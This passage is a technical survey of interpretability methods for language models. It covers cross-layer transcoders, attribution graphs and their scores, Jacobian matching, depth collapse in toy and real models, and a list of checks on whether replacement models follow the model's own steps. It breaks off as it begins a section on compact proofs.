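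The agreement also doesn't extend to other inputs, because the error terms don't change. Suppose a change earlier in the model would lower the real MLP's output to 2 and the CLT's prediction to 1.5. The local replacement model would still add the error term of 1.2 and give 2.7 instead of 2. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and can diverge from it further away.

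This construction is useful mainly because the simple sums that trace influence between transcoder features also work across tokens when attention and normalisation are frozen.

### The attribution graph

An attribution graph is a drawing of the local replacement model at work on its prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each position, the error terms and the likely output tokens. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

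$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le k < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,k})^\top J_k\, e_t,$$

where $d_s^{\,k}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $k$, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $J_k$ carries the signal from one to the other through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If $s$ has a strength of 2 and writes at three layers before $t$, with products of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, the arrow has a weight of 0.8. All the arrows into $t$ add up exactly to its score before the threshold. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph can't explain where their contribution came from.

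The main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym. The graph has three main paths:

- Features for "Digital" activate features that favour a D at the start of the completion.
- Features for "Analytics" activate one that favours an A in second place. Together with the features for "Digital", it supports a group that favours completions beginning with "DA".
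- Features for "Group" activate features that favour a G at the end.

The paths meet at features that favour "DAG". Features for being inside an acronym and for the N already written also raise the probability of "DAG", and each word affects the output directly, but more weakly, through attention heads alone. "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed.

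This account took a good deal of manual work. Three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, so the researchers grouped the three into one "supernode" and labelled it themselves. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method handled all the situations they needed.

### Pruning and scoring the graph

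Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the size of each arrow, ignoring its sign, and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows. With the rescaled weights in a matrix $\hat A$, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

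Pruning the graph keeps the nodes that together supply about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the arrows that supply about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the arrows, but reduces the behaviour the graph explains by only 20%.

Two scores measure how much of a graph runs through features and how much through error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give precise definitions:

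- **Completeness** is the share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output.
- **Replacement** is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and reaches it without passing through an error node.

The replacement score is much stricter than the completeness score. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature B, B gets 80% from feature A, and A gets 80% from a token, with the other 20% coming from an error node each time. Completeness is then 0.8, but replacement is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because it counts only the influence that starts at the token rather than at an error node.

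For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues show how the choice of pruning threshold trades size against completeness:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

This is a small graph. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows to account for one token. The simple diagrams in papers leave out most of these. Because the diagrams often omit parts that are necessary but dull, Ameisen and colleagues don't score them.

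### Changing features in the original model

Since the match on the prompt is guaranteed, the evidence for a graph has to come from interventions. Ameisen and colleagues run these in the original model, with attention held fixed.

In the acronym example, the researchers reversed the sign of each feature group's activity. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" group. Reversing the feature for A in second place barely affected the output until they multiplied the change by five. That group contains one feature, compared with six in the group for D, and it affects the output indirectly.

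Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the size path stayed mostly intact, but the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 and kept the original tens digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the researchers advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

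Some of these successes were to be expected. With attention frozen, a direct arrow from one feature to another is nearly certain to pass the test, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the arrow. The test is informative when it shows whether the effect also reaches a third feature and then the output. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each change and reported the one with the largest effect.

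Their broader tests are less open to this kind of selection. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity fell quickly over further layers. The graphs therefore predict the effects of a change fairly well over a few layers but poorly over many.

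### Why share features across layers

Separate transcoders at each layer can also produce attribution graphs, and they take much less compute. The main advantage of a CLT is shorter paths. In graphs of the same prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaced with features at layer 1.

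Such chains arise because the vectors in the residual stream tend to grow from layer to layer. Normalisation then shrinks older information relative to newer, so a model has to write a concept again, more strongly, to keep it readable. A single CLT feature can represent all these repetitions. However, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) argues that this ability also leads CLTs to skip steps that the model takes.

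Paths through the CLT are shorter and so pass through fewer error nodes, which raises its replacement score. On one prompt, the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders had 0.37, although their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78).

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how five organisations later repeated much of this work on open models. CLTs again beat per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, though not dramatically. On GPT-2, they did so even with roughly the same number of weights. The replications also found sensible circuits. For example, when Gemma 2 2B named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". The circuit also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

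One of their experiments showed that a replacement model can match the original model's outputs more closely while explaining them slightly less well. They trained a set of per-layer transcoders further to bring the replacement model's output probabilities closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the computation passes through readable features, also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

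### Larger dictionaries at lower cost

Zhuo and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, improved the way a CLT divides its active features among layers. The usual top-k rule gives each layer the same number. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, multiplies each feature's score by its overall decoder norm, pools the features from all layers, and keeps the highest on each token. They trained CLTs for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, with 32,768 features per layer, and scored graphs for 100 prompts. Every row here is a CLT, including the one with a fixed number per layer:

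| Rule for choosing active features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Fixed number per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

When the number of features could vary by layer, the CLT used an average of 12 to 14 for most of the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, and less than one for the last. BatchTopK did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK during training. It did worse after training because its fixed thresholds were too high, especially for rare features, and left too few features active.

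The increase in replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 is useful but modest. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction of the four but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features (L0). Replacement scores, like reconstruction errors, should therefore be reported with L0.

The number of active features is fixed in advance, so the software can skip the inactive ones, which made each training step 2.9 times as fast. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) use a similar shortcut in the free software library they describe in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features at each of 16 layers, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. Storing the model's activations beforehand would have needed about 20 terabytes. Rounding the numbers and compressing the files cut this to about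 4 terabytes but introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations.

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95, well above the figures for Qwen. The models differ, and the prompts may also differ in difficulty. Zhuo and colleagues kept only rare next tokens that hadn't appeared earlier in the text and that the model predicted correctly but not too confidently. The example graph in *CLT-Forge*, which scores 0.77, is for the much easier prompt 'The opposite of "large" is'.

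### Match rates of 97% and more

Some per-layer transcoders have much higher match rates. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models store and retrieve facts about a user in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*. They used Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the transcoders released with *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). The replacement models predicted the same next token as the originals on 97.3 to 98.7% of prompts.

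This doesn't show that per-layer transcoders do better than the CLT's 50%, because the two tests used different kinds of prompts. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, and at each model size the replacement differed from the original model on only two to four of the 150. Their prompts end partway through a fixed format, and in one task the model only has to choose between adding, updating, deleting and doing nothing. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, excluded the tokens that their model predicted most confidently.

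The larger doubt is that Mao and colleagues include error terms when they build their graphs and don't say whether they removed them to measure the match. If the terms stayed in, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed. The differences in output probabilities suggest that the terms may have stayed in. The average KL divergence was between 0.0004 and 0.0026, while Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues measured 0.33 on GPT-2 with the error terms removed. Different prompts and dictionaries could account for part of a gap that large, but probably not all of it.

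### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes sometimes completely hide why a model responded as it did. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features are inactive. Comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" reveals these features, but the researcher has to think of making that comparison.

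Each graph covers a single prompt, so Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. The CLT's own weights apply to every prompt, so in principle they could show the general method. The weight from one feature to another is the dot product of what the first writes, summed over the layers in between, with what the second reads. But millions of features share one residual stream, so features that are never active together can have large weights between them by accident. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest one in a million positive weights, many connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

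The most serious gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. They show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model found that token by matching the second "Aunt" with the word before "Sally". Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that this makes many of their graphs essentially useless.

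### Explaining where the model attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. An attention head decides where to look by giving each earlier position a score. If $x_q$ is the stream at the position doing the looking and $x_k$ the stream at a candidate position, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$ in the simplest designs. An SAE writes each of these vectors as a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for every pair:

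$$z_i\,z_j\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j,$$

plus terms for the SAE's constants and errors. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, but the researchers can sort them by size and read the largest.

Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carry the signal along each arrow in the graph. Between two features several layers apart, a signal can pass through any head, or none, at each layer. With 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 options at each layer, so five layers in between allow $13^5$, or 371,293, routes. They avoided this by putting a residual stream SAE at every layer, so that each arrow spans only one layer. But this brings the MLP layers and their nonlinear steps back into the graph, so the arrows through them lose the exactness that transcoders had provided.

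In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads respond to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the aunt-and-uncle features on the "Sally" token, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice case, the heads respond to features that mark a correct answer. Moving those features to option A or C changed the model's choice to that option. It is still unclear how the model computes the "correct answer" features, because error nodes prevent tracing them further back.

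The method explains a head's score for one position at a time. But where the head attends depends on how the scores for all positions compare, so an explanation may also have to cover why the head didn't attend to the others. Researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand.

Other groups have tried to replace attention as well. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes multitoken transcoders, in which each feature combines the attention patterns of the model's existing heads in its own proportions. Kamath and colleagues found that approaches of this kind let errors build up across layers until error nodes dominated the graph. OpenMOSS has added sparse attention units to the transcoders, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, can now draw the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains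 the model further to make its attention sparse, but the paper's graphs still hold the attention patterns fixed. The graphs in *CLT-Forge* and in *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, also hold them fixed.

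## Testing whether the replacement follows the model's own steps

A replacement model can give the same answers as the original while computing them differently, and its match rate won't show the difference. Olah built a tiny example in which a transcoder memorises what the model computes by a rule.

### Memorising an absolute value

Olah's model takes a list of numbers and drops the minus signs. It uses two ReLU neurons for each number:

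$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4. In the training data, each number is either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the model's own neurons.

Olah then added a repeated input, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$. The model handles $p$ by the same rule as everything else. But when $p$ made up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that responds specifically to $p$ and writes $p$ as its output. Olah calls this a datapoint feature:

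$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b)$$

With $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature has a strength of $3 - 2 = 1$ on $p$, so it writes exactly the right answer. It replaces three separate features, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The features for the first three numbers then have to stop responding to $p$, or the answer would be twice as large. In Olah's experiment, they did this by rotating.

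Suppose the feature for the first number now reads $x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$, and the features for the second and third follow the same pattern. All three features are zero on $p$ and correct when only one of the numbers is 1. But on $[1, 1, 0, \ldots]$ the model outputs 1 and 1, while the transcoder outputs ½ and ½. If such pairs are rare in the training data, this mistake will barely raise the average error.

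Datapoint features need both a repeated input and pressure to keep few features active. When Olah varied the two, their product determined whether the features formed. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and legal notices. A language model may have memorised some of these passages itself, in which case a datapoint feature describes the model correctly.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

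As a remedy, Olah proposes training the transcoder to respond to small changes as the model does. A layer's Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes for a small change in each input. At $p$, the model's table for the first three numbers has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The datapoint feature's table has a 1 in all nine places, because raising any of the three inputs raises all three outputs.

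Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the difference:

$$\|J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. For the datapoint feature it is 6, since six of the nine slopes are wrong by 1. A layer that reads and writes 1,000 numbers has a million slopes on every token, so calculating them all would take far too much compute. Instead, training compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to a small step in a random direction. Averaged over many directions, this is equivalent to comparing the whole tables. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

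A transcoder can satisfy this penalty by correcting its slopes with features that contribute almost nothing to its output. For example, the feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(100x - 99.9)$ has a strength of only 0.1 at $x = 1$, but a slope of 100. An L1 penalty on total feature strength would barely discourage such features. The tanh penalty is closer to a count of active features, so it discourages them more. Olah also suggests penalizing the size of each feature's contribution to the slopes.

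A perfect match may not be desirable, because of superposition. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for it and nine weak ones from the other things those neurons help represent. A transcoder that matched all ten patterns would reproduce this interference as well as the mechanism. A transcoder should therefore get closer to the model's Jacobian without matching it exactly, but nobody can say in advance how close it needs to be.

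### How well the slopes match in language models

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared the Jacobians of transcoders with that of the MLP layer in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The match seemed to get worse as the transcoders grew. That would be worrying if it holds up, because larger transcoders usually have lower reconstruction error, so that error would fall while the transcoder's computation became less like the MLP layer's.

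In one case, a transcoder broke addition into memorised pieces, with features for facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a simple transformation can do the arithmetic. The list of facts is accurate in a sense, but it misses this structure and requires many features.

Their alternative, MOLT, replaces the features with small matrices that switch on and off:

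$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Each unit $t$ in a MOLT applies its own matrix $U_tV_t$ to the input if the input extends far enough in the direction $e_t$. At the same L0, MOLTs matched the model's Jacobian much better than transcoders did. On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute.

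MOLTs match the model's slopes better partly because of how they are built. A transcoder feature reads one direction and writes one direction, so 50 active features can reproduce at most 50 independent patterns of slopes, while the matrix in a single MOLT unit can reproduce dozens or hundreds. MOLTs are also harder to interpret, because a reader has to understand what each matrix does as well as when it is active. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found some units whose function they could interpret, but many connections ran through units that pick out words like "is".

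In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the match in transcoders that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. At layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter model, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Some of the transcoder's features, which they call neuron features, read and write in almost the same directions as a single neuron in the original layer. These features alone scored as well as the whole transcoder, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

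A transcoder with few active features can't score 1, because the full Jacobian contains many more patterns than those features can represent. But in the late layers, keeping only the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than using transcoders. This weakens the case for transcoders, which researchers adopted because they thought neurons were too hard to read.

The other features could still be detecting something real. They detected common word pairs, such as "social security", far better than single neurons did, and Olah's argument about superposition gives a reason to expect that features a model spreads over many neurons would match poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only slopes, not larger interventions.

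Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building a model whose features they know. In one such testbed, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 1%, but the directions it wrote had an average cosine similarity of only 0.709 with the true ones. The average for an SAE was 0.465.

### Two steps that become one

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can differ from the model's own steps only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the model's output after every MLP layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can differ more, because a feature that reads the first layer can supply part of the last layer's output.

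*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines what training does with that freedom. Lange and colleagues posted the work on the forum LessWrong in February 2026, after a one-week research sprint, and it is also in the 2026 listings of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They set the weights of a two-layer model by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. The model computes

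$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d),$$

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons, two for each XOR:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

The second layer has one neuron, which combines their results:

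$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

When $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$, the first layer computes $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$ and $h = 1$, while $f$ and $g$ are both $\mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$. The second layer computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1) = 1$, so the answer is true. If $c$ changes to 1, the second pair no longer differs, so $h$ falls to 0 and $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-1) = 0$.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer, so it replaced the model's two-step computation with a one-step lookup table. Four of the features each activate on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and write the results of both layers at once. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding results.

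| Units active | Original model | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, when the answer is true | 2 | 1 |
| Second layer, when the answer is true | 1 | 0 |
| Both layers, when the answer is false | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| Average over the 16 inputs | 1.25 | About 2 |

A set of per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the model perfectly, but it kept both steps. Its second-layer features took only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ as input and were active only when the answer was true.

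An intervention shows that the CLT misrepresents the model's mechanism. If we stop the first layer's results from reaching the second, the model computes $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$ on every input and never outputs true. The CLT's features read $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ directly, so it would still predict 1 for the true combinations.

### Why the shortcut is cheap

Lange and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty, which increases very little when an already active feature writes to another layer. A CLT that limits the number of active features with top-k has no penalty for extra directions. The tanh penalty does increase with extra directions, but it uses the overall norm, so two directions of length 1 count as 1.41 instead of 2.

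If a feature with one direction has a value of 1 inside the tanh, its penalty is 0.76. A second direction of the same length raises the penalty to 0.89. Using a separate feature for the later layer would add another 0.76, nearly six times as much as the extra direction adds. For a feature that is already strongly active, the extra direction adds almost nothing to the penalty.

The penalty applies only to active features, so a large lookup table is penalized no more than a small one if only one entry is active at a time. A shortcut can therefore be worthwhile even though shallow networks usually need far more units than deep ones to do the same job. However, the size of the dictionary limits the table. With ten XORs instead of two, the same two-step design would need 21 neurons, while a lookup table would need 1,024 entries just for the true combinations. Lange and colleagues accept that this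 may rule out such shortcuts in larger problems and force a CLT to represent the steps.

Sparsity also doesn't fully explain the dictionary that training found. A CLT that copied the five neurons would have averaged 1.25 active features, if its decoder had a constant term. An ideal lookup table, with one feature for each of the 12 inputs that activate any neuron, would have averaged 0.75. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a shortcut, but the trained CLT averaged about 2 active features, making it less sparse than either alternative. The experiment shows that a CLT can fit perfectly and still skip a step, but it is weaker evidence about how often training will produce such a CLT.

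### Signs of depth collapse in GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs in language models take the same shortcut, which Lange and colleagues call depth collapse, they should rely disproportionately on features in the early layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small by training a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on 100 million tokens of web text, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active in each layer on average. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers.

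This imbalance comes from letting features write across layers, rather than from early layers containing more to describe. When Lange and colleagues trained the per-layer transcoders jointly, with one loss summed over all layers, they found about the same number of active features in each layer. Not every CLT has this imbalance, though. The one that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B-Base used more features than average in most of its middle layers.

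The next test used attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. Lange and colleagues measured how much of the positive contribution to the model's top prediction came from features at each layer, for both an existing CLT and Google's per-layer transcoders. They describe using 60 prompts, split equally among memorised passages, handwritten prompts and random sentences from the internet, but the caption of their graph gives the number as 45. The contributions built up steadily from the first layer to the last with the per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of them came from the first two layers with the CLT.

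Depth collapse would produce this result, but a faithful CLT could produce a similar one. If the model computes a concept at layer 2 and repeats it at the next 20 layers, a CLT graph attributes the whole contribution to layer 2, while per-layer transcoders spread it across all of those layers. The two dictionaries also came from different groups, so they may differ in other ways that affect the result.

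Shabalin and Piotrowski found another possible sign in two open CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The less a feature resembled any single neuron, the more of its output it wrote to later layers, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the model and layer. They take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are unfaithful. But a feature for a concept that several layers compute together would also resemble no single neuron and write to many layers, so the correlation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

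### The MIT licence

Lange and colleagues then examined a prediction for which the two kinds of dictionary give different explanations. The MIT licence, a standard text for sharing software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with near certainty, and the question is whether it has simply memorised the sentence.

The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of late features working together. One makes any form of the word "sell" more likely. The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and makes another verb in the same form, such as "build" or "move", more likely. These groups receive input from general circuits for grammar and for legal text, and some input directly from the words of the licence. On this account, the model combines its general language abilities with a small memorised correction.

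The CLT had a feature for "sell" and another that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both get their input mainly from features in the first two layers that respond to particular words or are active nearly all the time. If this account is right, the model has memorised the passage and doesn't use grammar. Lange and colleagues couldn't find any CLT feature that corresponds to the verb-list group.

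They made several checks on whether that group is real:

- A language model wrote 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and 20 controls. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the 20 prompts and in none of the controls.
- Weakening the features on the licence text changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling".
- In an invented licence with a similar list of verbs, the same features were active, and changing them pushed the predictions towards forms such as "publishing" and "printing".

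The model can't have memorised a newly invented licence, so the last result is good evidence that the features do something general. If they do, merging them into a feature for one memorised passage leaves out a step the model takes.

This evidence still comes from only one prompt, and the features failed to activate on nearly half of the lists where they should have. Steering shows that a direction can change the model's answer, but not that the model relies on that direction when it reads the real licence. Nobody knows the true circuit, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT may be right here and the intermediate step may be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The toy model result was decisive because the correct answer was known, but the GPT-2 and Gemma experiments have no known answer to check against.

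### Objections and replies

A reader on LessWrong objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on numbers other than 1 and −1. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting, perhaps in real models too, but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Two models could both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and testing their answers would not tell them apart. The reader replied that only the wrong predictions were a concern, whatever we call them.

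The toy model gives some support to each side. An idealised lookup feature for the true combination $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$, $d = 1$ would be $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$. At $a = 0.8$, $b = -0.8$, $c = -0.8$, $d = 0.8$, both this feature and the model output 0.2. Four such features, one for each true combination, reproduce the model's second layer whenever all the inputs lie between −1 and 1. They fail outside that range, for example at $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 0$, where the model outputs 1 and the lookup features output 0.

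So unfamiliar inputs can expose the shortcut, but someone could try many without finding one that does. The intermediate values are more revealing. If the lookup feature also writes the first layer's results, as in the trained CLT, it gives 0.2 at the first of these points, while the model has 0.6. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict outputs in familiar conditions, but it matters for finding out whether a model works out an answer or has memorised it, because that depends on the steps.

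Another reader found the results on early layers compelling, but thought the licence case might show only that this CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that missing features in middle layers are exactly the problem, and that this case shouldn't be a one-off because the loss function encourages such omissions. That argument makes more cases likely but doesn't show how common they are. Lange said the group was working on further case studies.

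The same reader asked whether it matters if a one-layer CLT can do the whole task. Lange replied that such a CLT can reconstruct everything perfectly but can't be faithful, because the real circuit has two steps.

The most direct challenge is to the remedy Lange and colleagues suggested, which was to add up the decoder norms layer by layer, as the basic crosscoder does. They hadn't trained a CLT this way, but Hansen had tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how the active features were spread across layers. The change also widened the range of decoder norms, which made the penalty harder to tune. Hansen suggested that a separate penalty on the norms might help.

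Hansen's trial was informal and came without figures, but the result makes sense if the sum of norms still goes inside a tanh. If a feature's value inside the tanh is already 3, a second direction of equal length raises it to 4.2 with the overall norm and to 6 with the sum, but the penalty rises by no more than 0.005 in both cases. Applying tanh to each layer's norm before adding the results would add a separate penalty for every extra layer.

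Lange and colleagues also propose letting each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Features could still skip steps within those five layers, but not jump from the start of the model to the end. They haven't tested this either.

### An order for the checks

Until a training method prevents these shortcuts, researchers have to check the circuits they care about. It makes sense to first test whether a suspected step exists, and to leave the open-ended search for failures until last.

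1. **Ablate the connection between layers.** Choose a layer where the CLT shows little activity, and stop the later layer from reading what that layer adds for the concept in question. If the layers only reinforce the same concept, the behaviour should largely survive. If it breaks, the later layer was using an intermediate result that the CLT has left out. Removing a neuron by itself is less informative, because that can weaken the behaviour in both cases.

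2. **Perturb the features and the replacement.** Compare the Jacobians for small changes, then make larger changes in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains why the original matters. When researchers swap a Texas feature for a California one, the answer "Sacramento" comes from the original model, so the test is partly independent of the transcoder that suggested it. Researchers can also replace only some of the layers, so that the remaining ones have to work with the replacement's activations. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), removing one term from the training loss left the error in the activations low but made the outputs much worse under this test. A successful intervention may still not identify the circuit. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate earlier findings about how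 models plan rhymes, using open models and open CLTs. The interventions had the expected pattern of effects, but no probe found the planned word at the line break where the original work had located it. A steering test can also succeed trivially, if the feature directly promotes the very word that counts as success.

3. **Compare the CLT with per-layer transcoders.** Run both on the same prompts and look for intermediate features that only one of them contains, then test those features in the original model. Comparing the number of active features at each layer may also reveal a collapse into the early layers. Agreement between the two is reassuring but not conclusive, since per-layer transcoders can memorise repeated passages too.

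4. **Test inputs outside the training distribution.** Choose inputs on which the competing accounts predict different results, such as an invented licence that keeps the list of verbs but changes the wording around it. Compare the intermediate activations as well as the final answer, because a lookup table can be right about the answer and wrong about everything that led to it.

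## Proof length as a measure of understanding

Checks on a circuit can show that an explanation is wrong, but they cover only the inputs someone tries, while a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed turning an explanation of a model into a proof about its performance and using the proof's length to measure how good the explanation is. Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about neural networks and became a way to grade explanations because the proofs were so hard to get.

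### What counts as a proof

The theorem says that a model's accuracy on some set of inputs is at least $b$. Its proof has two parts:

1. A program that reads a model's weights and outputs a number.
2. An argument that, for any weights whatsoever, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy.

Running the program on a particular model then proves a bound for that model. The argument is short compared with the weights, so the record of running the program makes up nearly all of the proof's length. Gross and colleagues therefore measure length by the number of arithmetic operations. They measure the explanation's faithfulness by how close $b$ is to the true accuracy.

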